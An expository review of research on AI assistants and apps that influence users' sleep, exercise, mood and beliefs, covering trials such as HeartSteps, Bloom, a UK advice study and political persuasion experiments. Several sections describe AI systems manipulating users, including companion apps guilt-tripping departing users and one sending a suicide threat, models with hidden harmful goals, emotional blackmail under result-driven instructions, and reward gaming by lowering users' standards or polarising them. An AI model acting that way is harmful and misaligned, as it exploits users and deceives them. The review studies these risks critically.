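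Sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, is harder to screen for. Sweetman and colleagues report that 30–40% of people with insomnia also have it, and that most people with apnoea have no diagnosis. Apnoea can make people sleepy before treatment starts, and sleep restriction may add to that, but apnoea need not rule out treatment. Sweetman and colleagues' programme checked sleepiness every week and could relax the schedule in response. Average sleepiness did not rise at any session in either the 43 participants with insomnia alone or the 19 who probably also had apnoea. Nineteen people are too few to rule out rare accidents, and the result may not hold without the weekly checks.

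Mania is another concern, because losing sleep can trigger it in people with bipolar disorder. OASIS had no exclusion criteria apart from its entry requirements, although Sleepio gave a more lenient sleep window to students who reported other mental health problems. At week 10, the treated students had twice the odds of scoring above the cutoff for mania, and the difference had barely narrowed by week 22. Freeman and colleagues note that the questionnaire asks about cheerfulness, confidence and talkativeness, so some of these students may simply have felt better. For the same reason, an AI scored on well-being could earn more reward as a user became manic.

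According to *Sleep-inducing algorithms*, behavioural sleep programmes are largely ineffective for people who do shift, on-call or gig work, and the standard advice to avoid naps and caffeine can conflict with what keeps these workers alert.

A general-purpose assistant could suggest a later bedtime without asking about any of this, and it might not know that the user drives a delivery van.

### Messages that lengthen the night

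An assistant could also try a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), which is much lighter than therapy and uses current data to decide when and how to prompt someone to change a behaviour. Researchers can test the prompts in a micro-randomized trial, which repeatedly randomizes which prompts each person gets and measures what happens next.

*Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers* (Takeuchi, Ishizawa and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with 81 workers, 67 of whom provided enough data. Two weeks of wristband recordings had shown which workers slept irregularly. For another two weeks, each worker had a 50% chance each day of receiving a message that told them how many minutes more or less than average they had slept and asked them to stabilize their sleep.

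At the start of the trial, a message lengthened the next night's sleep by an estimated 40 minutes (95% confidence interval 9 to 71 minutes). The effect shrank by about four minutes a day, and a second model showed no clear effect after the first week. Irregular sleepers gained 59 minutes at first, while regular sleepers gained nothing.

The trial compared nights after a message with other nights, so it can't show that the messages increased sleep overall. The workers slept less on average during the trial than in the two weeks before it, and Takeuchi and colleagues suspect that changes in work during the pandemic were the cause. The irregular sleepers did become more regular, but the researchers had classed them as irregular based on two particular weeks, and people selected for extreme results tend to be less extreme the next time, even without an intervention.

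Takeuchi and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to personalize such interventions. Messages about short nights produced the clearest gains, at first adding 68 minutes of sleep. A system rewarded for the next night's sleep could therefore learn to message people mainly after short nights, which seems reasonable. If it could also choose the standard for a short night, it could tell people more often that they had slept too little.

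### When tracking sleep causes worry

Repeatedly telling people they slept badly could make their next night worse. Pham (2026), in *Orthosomnia*, reviews an account of insomnia in which sleep depends partly on not trying to sleep, so monitoring sleep and striving for it can keep a person awake. Orthosomnia is an excessive preoccupation with perfect sleep, often reinforced by sleep-tracker scores.

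Nobody knows how common orthosomnia is. Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, surveyed 523 adults, mostly young women. They counted people as cases if they used a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, did not have severe general anxiety and scored high on a questionnaire about worry over sleep. The prevalence was 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0%, depending on the cutoff for the questionnaire score. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* objects that the questionnaire was built from the statements of insomnia patients and was never meant to measure orthosomnia.

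Tracker users in the survey worried more about sleep than other people did, but worried people may be more likely to buy trackers. *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal or subjective sleep continuity in healthy sleepers* describes a small experiment that tested for a causal effect by giving healthy sleepers false reports of poor sleep. The reports did not affect their mental arousal before sleep or their own ratings of sleep continuity. In *Sleep in the age of technology*, a survey of app users, respondents reported good effects more often than bad ones.

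One precaution is to send fewer messages. In *SAGE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed a sleep assistant based on a language model that contacts the user unprompted only after a large change, such as a 30% departure from her seven-day average. They have not yet tested it with users. Sending fewer messages probably matters most for people with insomnia. They stand to gain the most from treatment, but in the survey *The use and subjective experience of sleep apps*, young adults with insomnia reported more negative effects from the apps than other young adults did.

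## Routine, schedule and surroundings

JITAIs for physical health are mostly designed to get people to move more. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) cites a review of 45 studies, 39 of which measured physical activity. To follow a prompt to take a walk, the user has to change her routine to fit it in. An assistant that controls her calendar, phone settings or home lighting could change her day without asking her to do anything.

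### How a JITAI works

A phone or wristband collects data, such as the user's location and recent steps, and a decision rule determines the response. One rule in the review sends a prompt if someone has taken fewer than 100 steps in the past hour. The prompt is meant to change an immediate outcome, such as steps in the next half hour, and many such changes are meant to add up to a long-term outcome, such as lower blood pressure. For the student, the data might be her calendar and phone use, and the prompt might suggest that she start revising. The immediate outcome might be an hour of revision, and the long-term outcome her exam mark.

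Researchers usually write the decision rule in advance, but software can also learn one from users' responses. It learns faster when rewards arrive often, so these systems tend to use the immediate outcome as the reward. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that whether improving that outcome also improves lasting health is a separate question.

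*Micro-Randomized Trials*, by Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, describes the design that Takeuchi and colleagues used for their sleep messages. Suppose the software decides at random each day, with a 50% chance, whether the student's phone suggests a walk at 12:30. If she averages 300 steps in the next half hour with a prompt and 250 without one, the estimated effect is 50 steps. Because the days are chosen at random, differences in weather and workload tend to even out over many days and people. Researchers can also check whether prompts work better at home than at work, or early in the trial than late.

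As with the sleep messages, this comparison can't show the app's overall effect. If the student takes her usual evening walk at lunchtime instead, her half-hour count rises but her daily total stays the same. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* is the protocol for a year-long trial of this kind in which every participant gets the app after a week without it, so no group goes the whole year without the app.

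### HeartSteps

That protocol is for HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* describes its first trial, which lasted six weeks and had 44 participants. Up to five times a day, at times participants had chosen, software chose at random whether to send a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to break up sitting, or nothing.

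*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions* found that at the start of the trial, a walking suggestion added 271 steps in the next half hour, more than doubling the number people took. Averaged over the whole trial, the gain was 59 steps, or 24%, which is roughly half a minute of walking. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. Averaged across both kinds, a suggestion added 35 steps, just short of statistical significance.

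*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents the next version's algorithm, which learns when to send walking suggestions to people with mildly raised blood pressure. Its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps taken in the next 30 minutes. Going from 50 steps to 100 therefore counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000, so getting someone out of a chair earns more reward than extending a walk by the same number of steps.

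An algorithm that maximized only this reward might send too many suggestions, because each one tends to help at first and do harm later, as people tire of them. Liao and colleagues therefore track a "dosage", X, which measures how many suggestions the user has recently had:

- If the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision, the new dosage is 0.95X + 1.
- If it hasn't, the new dosage is 0.95X.

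With five decisions a day, a suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in a little under three days. Each night, the algorithm estimates η(X), the future reward it would lose by sending one more suggestion at dosage X. It also updates its estimate of the immediate gain, which is uncertain. It then sends a suggestion with this probability:

P(immediate gain > η(X)), kept between 0.1 and 0.8

If η were zero, only the next half hour would count. Here a longer horizon protects the user, because the algorithm sends fewer prompts when it expects more of them to reduce her later walking. The estimate of that loss is based partly on the first trial, whose participants were healthy. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that using the earlier data makes learning more stable but probably introduces some bias, since people with raised blood pressure may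 respond differently.

The limits of 0.1 and 0.8 keep the algorithm experimenting and help researchers analyse the data afterwards. They also mean that a user sometimes gets a suggestion that the algorithm predicts will do more harm than good. Someone who buys a study assistant, unlike someone who joins a trial, may not expect to be part of an experiment.

The algorithm counts burden only as a loss of future steps. If a user finds the suggestions irritating but walks just as much, her irritation doesn't lower the algorithm's score. Whatever the score, the app sends no suggestion when sensors indicate that she may be driving. It also sends separate messages about sitting still, but not within an hour of another notification or when she has asked not to be disturbed. To limit the burden, the designers aimed for an average of 1.5 of these messages a day. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online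 Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) found that the system met this target on average across 82 participants, but not for every individual.

### Why prompts stop working

Other prompts have also become less effective over time. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* reports a trial with 93 participants in which the texts may have increased steps, but by less as time went on. In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) model this as habituation, in which repeated prompts lose their effect and partly regain it after a break. A system based on their model could send fewer prompts, each with a greater effect.

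A fading effect can also be a good sign. If the student now walks every lunchtime without a prompt, the prompt can add nothing more, and a micro-randomized trial will show its effect shrinking to zero. In *HabitWalk*, a study of how such habits form, Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues (2024) measured the strength of a walking habit in 24 people every day for 105 days and found that it developed very differently from person to person.

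Liao and colleagues found that after a run of suggestions, people in the first HeartSteps trial responded less to the next one and also tended to walk less later. Burden or habituation seems a more likely explanation than habit formation, since later walking should have stayed steady or increased if the suggestions had built a habit.

A successor trial, scheduled to begin in autumn 2026, changes what the algorithm is rewarded for. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, plan to score it on a weekly questionnaire about how being active feels, because people who feel better about exercise tend to do more of it later. Their model also accounts for the burden of badly timed suggestions, which may lead a user to open the app less, leave her wristband off or skip surveys. The algorithm treats these as signs that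 she finds the app less useful, and finding it less useful may make her feel worse about exercise in later weeks. The researchers have so far tested the design only in simulation.

This reward makes the user's attitude the outcome, so a system could in principle improve her answers without getting her to exercise more. This system has little scope to do that because it can only choose whether to send a suggestion. People also keep control of the larger choices. Gazi and colleagues report that the research team has changed the reward and removed prompts that didn't work between HeartSteps trials.

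### A coach that edits the plan

Bloom, an exercise app developed at Stanford, has a language model coach that talks through the user's week with her, writes an exercise plan and edits it when she asks. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 26 people to the full app and 28 to a version without the language model. The second group made their plans from a menu and got notifications based on templates. Both groups had a garden on their phone's lock screen that grew as they completed their plans.

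Over four weeks, participants walked about 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 36% to 72%. Every participant had some version of the app, and all were paid and regularly surveyed, so something other than the app may have caused part of the increase. People with the coach increased their activity less at first than people without it and kept it up slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect modest effects.

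The coach seemed to have more effect on people's attitudes. On five-point scales, people's belief that their current activity was good for them rose by 1.2 points with the coach and 0.8 without. Satisfaction with their activity rose by 1.4 points compared with 1.0, and enjoyment by 0.3 compared with 0.2. Jörke and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. They suggest that such changes in attitude may help people stay active for longer, but a four-week trial can't show whether they do.

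An AI scored on satisfaction would therefore have scored higher with the coach, while one scored on steps would not. The change in attitude was a little like that of the student who becomes content with a mark of 60, but it did not always involve a lower standard. One participant learned from the coach that digging holes in the garden counts as exercise, which is true. Another felt that the coach was "talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan.

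Participants mostly credited the plans, notifications and garden with keeping them going, more than the conversations. They used the coach most often to reschedule or swap activities, for example replacing a planned workout with a bike ride. The edits appeared in the chat, so users could see what had changed. People with the coach completed 87% of their planned activity time, compared with 83% without it. That percentage would be a risky reward to give a coach, because the coach could raise it by planning less activity.

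### Advice that fills the week

Advice often adds activities to a person's week, unlike moving a bike ride to Thursday. *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems* (Barry and Adelina, 2025) compared additive advice, which tells people to start something or do more of it, with subtractive advice, which tells them to stop or do less. In the first study, 240 people in the United States read descriptions of people with symptoms of depression or anxiety. They gave an average of 2.8 pieces of additive advice and 0.9 pieces of subtractive advice per description. In comments on Reddit, the averages were 1.9 and 0.2. There was no detectable difference in the advice based on how many activities someone already had.

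The gap narrowed to 3.3 versus 2.7 when the researchers explained the two kinds of advice and asked for the subtractive kind first. It disappeared when people advised a close friend, perhaps because they knew what the friend could drop.

Barry and Adelina also gave 16 descriptions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and collected 50 answers to each. Like the human participants, GPT-4o favoured additive advice, and it gave more of it than any of them did. When a person's only listed problems were harmful activities such as gambling, human advisers gave a roughly even mix of additive and subtractive advice, but GPT-4o still mostly told the person to do more. Newer models may behave differently.

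These studies counted pieces of advice and did not follow anyone who took it. Additive advice may be better, as participants in one of the studies believed, but it takes time. Suppose the student accepts suggestions to walk, stretch, keep a journal, meditate and cook a proper dinner, and each takes 20 minutes a day. She now needs almost 12 more hours a week. In the Pittsburgh sleep experiment, the extra sleep seemed to come out of screen time, which many students might be glad to lose. The student's 12 hours could also come out of her revision, sleep or friendships. As with the cleared evenings, the assistant's score may leave these losses out.

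Barry and Adelina recommend that chatbots suggest things to give up, or ask what a person already does. Another approach is to account for the effort a change requires. At Google, Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) built a coaching system that simulates how changes in steps, sleep and exercise would affect a person over 12 weeks. It ranks the changes by their projected health benefit, minus a penalty for effort based on the person's past behaviour. Professional coaches preferred the resulting plans in 71% of blind comparisons with plans that didn't use the simulations. Nobody has yet followed the plans. The health measure is also calculated partly from steps, sleep and exercise, so walking more improves the score by definition, even if the person's health doesn't improve.

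### An agent that rewrites its own reminders

Rezaee and Boccagno built a prototype in which an AI agent decides what reminders to send and when. It runs on Home Assistant, an open-source platform for automating lights, thermostats and other devices. The agent is Claude Code, a tool from Anthropic that can edit files and run programs. The only user was Rezaee, who set a personal sleep goal.

At a scheduled time, Home Assistant starts the agent, which then does the following:

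1. It reads an instruction file, written in plain language, that lists the data to review and the changes it may make.
2. It reviews the past 30 days of data on sleep, steps, phone use, television and bedtime routine, and checks whether there is enough data to draw a conclusion.
3. It decides whether to add, change, keep or remove phone reminders, with a cap of three a day.
4. It saves a log of the data it reviewed, its decisions and its reasons.

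The user can change how the agent works by editing the instruction file, without touching the software.

The system ran eight times between 14 and 20 August 2026. In the first three runs, the agent found no clear pattern and changed nothing. On 16 August, it found that lower step counts tended to go with shorter sleep, and it added an afternoon reminder to walk. In the last four runs, it kept the reminder and noted that too little time had passed to judge the effect on sleep.

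This showed that the parts worked together, which was the aim of the study. Rezaee and Boccagno did not test whether the reminder improved sleep, or whether the agent was right to add it. More walking might have helped Rezaee sleep, but a busy day or an illness could also have reduced both walking and sleep. Of the 30 days the agent reviewed on 16 August, 29 should also have been in the previous day's review, when it found no clear pattern. Either the one new day of data changed the result, or the agent judged almost the same data differently. Someone who reads the log can notice this.

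The test also provided little evidence about the cap, because there was never more than one active reminder. The only user had helped build the system, so it is unclear whether other people would understand the instruction file or find the reminders a burden. The agent's only change was to add a task, although it had data on phone and television use and could have suggested less of either.

### Prompts, defaults and changes made for the user

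Rezaee and Boccagno note that the same system could also speak through smart speakers or adjust the lights. This is a small technical step, but the user can ignore a phone reminder more easily than a dark room.

A nudge is a way of steering people's choices without taking any options away. Phone prompts are one kind, and defaults, which are settings that apply unless the user changes them, are another. An assistant with enough access can also simply make a change. Here is how each might work if the student's assistant wanted her to revise on the evening of choir practice:

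| Approach | What the assistant does | If the student does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Suggests revising instead of going to choir | She can go to choir as planned |
| Default | Tells her it will cancel choir unless she objects by noon | The assistant cancels |
| Change made for her | Cancels choir and tells her afterwards, or not at all | Choir is already cancelled |

A prompt changes nothing unless the student acts on it, which keeps her in control but also means the prompt can fail. Dimmed lights or a silenced phone need no decision from her, so they may keep working after she has stopped reading notifications. The HeartSteps trials tested only messages, so they can't show how large or lasting the effects of such changes would be.

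As prompts lose their effect, this also changes what an AI learns to do. Suppose a prompt gets the student to revise on one evening in five, while clearing her calendar does so on four in five. An assistant scored on revision would gain four times as much by clearing her calendar, and the advantage grows if she starts to ignore the prompts altogether. So an assistant that may use either method is likely to change her calendar more often just when she shows less interest in its suggestions.

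The assistant can also misread the user's silence. Zhao warns that a missing response may mean that someone has disengaged. If she doesn't answer a prompt, her evening stays as it was, whatever the reason. But a default takes effect unless she objects, so the assistant treats her silence as agreement even if she was in a lecture and never saw the message.

Still, some people will want changes made for them. A student who knows she ignores reminders might ask the assistant to silence her phone at ten every night until the exam. That would be more useful than another notification, and she could turn the sound back on at any time. Cancelling her choir practice without telling her would be harder to reverse, because the choir may have given her solo to someone else by the time she finds out.

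## Mood and persuasion

Even without access to her calendar, an assistant could get the student to miss choir practice. It could try to change her beliefs by arguing that she would learn more by revising that evening, or change her mood by making her feel guilty about singing so close to an exam. In trials so far, AI has been good at changing what people think and do, but much worse at making them feel better for long.

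### The UK advice trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of both effects in 2,302 people from across the UK. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Participants chose a topic from health, careers and relationships and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups, and each participant talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a personal problem, and the control group discussed hobbies. In the eight advice groups, the model's instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included the participant's personal details and survey answers.

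Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Including personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two instructions made no clear difference.

The model also made suggestions about hobbies, so the control group had advice to follow too. The 16-point gap is therefore a difference between two kinds of advice. No group went without an AI, so the trial can't show how many people would have done the same things anyway. For example, someone who asks about changing jobs may already have half decided to do it.

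More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes, and the rate did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. The researchers had GPT-4o grade the stakes by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each participant's main piece of advice was. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't adjust their trust to what could go wrong. But the advice was mostly sound, a filter replaced any reply that looked harmful, and acting on sensible advice about a serious problem is not a mistake. The trial didn't test whether people would have rejected bad advice.

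Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and other matters into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, that difference had gone, and neither group had a lasting gain. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and start to feel better.

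All the figures for how often people followed advice are self-reported. A participant who meant to phone her brother but didn't might say she had, because she is embarrassed or misremembers. If both groups exaggerated equally, the gap between them would still be informative, but people who had asked for help with a real problem may have felt more pressure to say they had acted. Bank records or step counts could be used to verify some of these reports.

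An assistant used daily for six weeks also differs from a single session because it could ask whether the student had followed yesterday's advice and try again if she hadn't. Its influence might grow as it learned more about her, or fade as the effect of the HeartSteps prompts did. The researchers also told participants to treat the advice with caution, which an ordinary product may do less prominently.

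### Can an app improve mood for longer?

A six-week trial of the well-being app Flourish found small gains. In the app, a chatbot called Sunnie asks users how they feel, talks it through with them and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates on three US campuses either to use the app at least twice a week or to wait for access. By week 6, the app group reported more positive feelings than the waiting group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their sense of belonging rose, and their loneliness fell faster than the waiting group's.

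The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress, and it didn't clearly increase students' confidence about their academic work. On this evidence, an assistant scored on exam marks would have little reason to cheer a student up instead of teaching her or moving her bedtime, although the trial did not measure grades.

Flourish may have done better than the single conversation because students used it for weeks and it prompted them to spend time with other people. But its control group was also easier to outperform, because students on a waiting list get no attention and have no reason to expect to feel better, whereas the UK control group had a pleasant chat. Two authors work for the company and sit on its board, and another advises it and owns shares. The last measurements were at week 6, so it is unclear how long the gains lasted.

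The advantage can disappear when the control group has something enjoyable to do. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health compared with the games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

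### Five days with the same adviser

Repeated conversations with a chatbot can change how people regard it, even when their mood hardly changes. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had no information about people in one group, summaries of the previous days' conversations for those in another, and a summary of a long questionnaire for those in a third.

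In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot, rate it as more competent and report taking more of its advice. Personal information did not speed up the growth in closeness, and it may have put people off at first. After the first session, both personalised groups reported taking less advice than the other group, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The group with conversation summaries had no earlier conversations to summarise that day, so the instruction to personalise may have caused the difference, rather than the information itself.

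This seems to conflict with the UK trial, where personal details raised the share of people who followed advice by four points, but the two trials measured different things. Akbulut and colleagues asked about uptake right after each conversation, while Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later whether people had acted. Knowing more about the person had a modest effect in both trials.

The chatbot that remembered earlier conversations may have led its users to share more personal information. The number of personal disclosures in their messages grew faster than in the group without personalisation. When asked, however, these users did not report opening up more than the others, possibly because they had not noticed.

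After the five days, people in two of the groups also felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The group whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not. The drop looks like a side effect, but an assistant scored on how often the student consults it would score higher if she stopped asking her sister. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effects of daily AI use from those of answering the same questions every day.

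### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest trials of AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 0-to-100 scale before and after the conversation. On average, models instructed to persuade moved opinion by 9.4 points more than a control condition did. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

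The researchers then tried to raise that figure in several ways:

- **More facts.** Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values did worse than the simple instruction.
- **Training for persuasion.** The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. The chatbot generated at least 12 replies each time and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for open-source models, and it made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.
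- **Bigger models.** Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of 1.6 points.
- **Personal information.** Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points.

An assistant trained to get the student to skip choir could use the same selection method, targeting her decision instead of her political opinion. It would not need to know much about her. But she has probably thought about choir far more than most people have thought about a political issue like housing policy.

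Changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model that the researchers told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce twenty claims in ten minutes runs out of accurate ones.

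Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8 and members of the public by 5. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

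The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A designer could weaken a persuasive assistant by making its replies shorter and slower, although that would also make it a worse tutor.

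The AI also persuaded people to give money. Participants who had talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on another subject, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The AI therefore changed what people did as well as what they said. The UK advice trial could measure behaviour only through self-report. However, the donations were small, and people can give up 21 pence much more easily than an activity such as a choir.

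### How long it lasts

Persuasion lasts longer than the lift in mood from a pleasant chat, but most of it fades too. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Among participants in the 2026 study who answered a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

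Much smaller studies have looked at other kinds of belief. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of 47 people, reports shifts that were still present after two weeks.

An assistant with six weeks could repeat the argument before the effect wore off. It might not need to, since the student only has to stay persuaded long enough to leave the choir. Similarly, the charity kept the donations after the donors' enthusiasm faded.

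### Whether people notice

People may know that an AI is trying to persuade them and still be unable to tell whether its claims are true. In the 2026 trials, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Their feeling of having learned a lot was associated about as strongly with false claims as with true ones.

A goal that the AI keeps hidden is even harder to notice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to spend more time on their career or on improving their quality of life. In some conversations, the model had secret instructions to serve a harmful goal, such as putting productivity before well-being or making the user dependent on it. In others, its hidden goal was helpful, or it had none. Participants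 rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, for example that overworking can improve life outcomes.

Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, though many people barely moved and some moved a long way. This average counts movement in either direction and includes conversations with no hidden goal, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. A harmful hidden goal roughly doubled the odds that a participant would shift towards the harmful belief, which is better evidence of the goal's effect. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, so they can't say how long the shifts lasted.

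Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for detecting manipulative language to the conversations, and almost none of the resulting scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak correlation of 0.14. GPT-4o did better when it read the conversation and predicted the person's new rating directly, with a correlation of 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. A company that wants to know whether its assistant is changing users' beliefs should probably measure those beliefs as well as search transcripts for manipulative language.

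*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which some participants received a warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in political attitudes by about half. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no clear further difference. Trust in AI in general did not clearly fall.

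Half of the change remained even though people had just read the warning. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether a warning also weakens persuasion that people would welcome, such as being talked into seeing a doctor. A student who reads that her assistant has reasons to keep her revising might resist a good argument for starting with the hardest chapter as well as a bad argument for leaving the choir.

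### Guilt at the end of a chat

Emotional pressure is easier to notice than a one-sided set of facts, but it can still work. Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, often make money from advertising and subscriptions, so their makers benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with one of six manipulative tactics, such as trying to make the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or writing as though it were physically holding the user back.

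According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, five of the six apps used such tactics. De Freitas and colleagues had included Flourish as a contrast because they expected it not to use them. De Freitas is the adviser and shareholder mentioned earlier, which is a reason for an independent audit.

In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these replies increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase was explained by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Some people presumably stayed to find out what the companion wanted to tell them, and others to object. Both would count as successes in an app that measures satisfaction by the length of the chat.

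People rated the messages as more manipulative and said they would be more likely to leave the app, especially after needy or coercive ones. As with clickbait, a companion scored on a single chat would gain from guilt-tripping the user, but one scored on a year of use might lose by it, if people leave when they say they will. A companion can also use the tactic only when a user says goodbye, which happened in about 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections of chatbot data. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users would face the tactic most often.

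*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes more extreme cases, drawn from interviews and chat logs. Its 16 participants had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes begged for love. One sent a suicide threat when its user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker see these as designs that serve the product to the user's detriment. But a model could also write such lines because they are common in romantic fiction, and chat logs alone can't show which explanation is right. The sample is also too small to show how common the behaviour is.

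### When the instructions demand a result

Telling a model to reach a particular result can be enough to make it use more emotional pressure. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, including emotional support, shopping and life planning. An AI judge scored each four-turn conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

The researchers also changed the instructions for two of the models. One version told the model to prioritize a set result, such as steering the user to a particular option or keeping the conversation going. With these instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.70 points higher on encouraging dependency and 0.36 higher on emotional blackmail. It misled the user less, inventing fewer facts and making fewer false appeals to authority. The user's resistance also fell.

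Part of this result is less surprising because one of the goals Yue and colleagues used was to make the user more dependent, and a model that encourages dependency when told to is following instructions. The rise in emotional blackmail is more informative, though it was small on a ten-point scale. Models may also learn to please or flatter people without being told to, if their training rewards users' approval.

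The instructions could also reduce the pressure. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score fell by 1.41 for dependency and 1.03 for emotional blackmail. Both drops were larger than the increases caused by the demand for a result. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, neither set of instructions made much difference to how well the user resisted.

GPT-4o played the user in all these conversations and also judged them. It may give in to guilt more or less readily than a person would, and it can't show later effects such as lost sleep. As the judge, it could also read the tested model's private reasoning, so it may have spotted strategies that a real user would miss. A study assistant told only to get the student to revise might try guilt after its arguments had failed, but it would take a trial with real students to find out how often this happens and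 how many of them would skip choir because of it.

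## What the person wants and how they judge success

Guilt and argument can change what the student does on a given evening. An assistant scored on her satisfaction could also raise its score by getting her to settle for 60 instead of 75, or by narrowing her tastes until she rarely rates its exercises badly.

### A recommender that polarized its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built an early simulation of this problem, presented in 2021 and published in 2023 as *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender sent a simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned a point for each click. The strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The researchers designed the users so that articles from the opposing side gradually made them more likely to click on articles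 from their own side, up to 75%.

Sending this user only left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks if her preferences stayed the same. If eight right-wing articles (an invented figure) were enough to raise her click rate on left-wing articles to its ceiling, those eight would get about one click and the 22 left-wing articles that followed would get 16 or 17.

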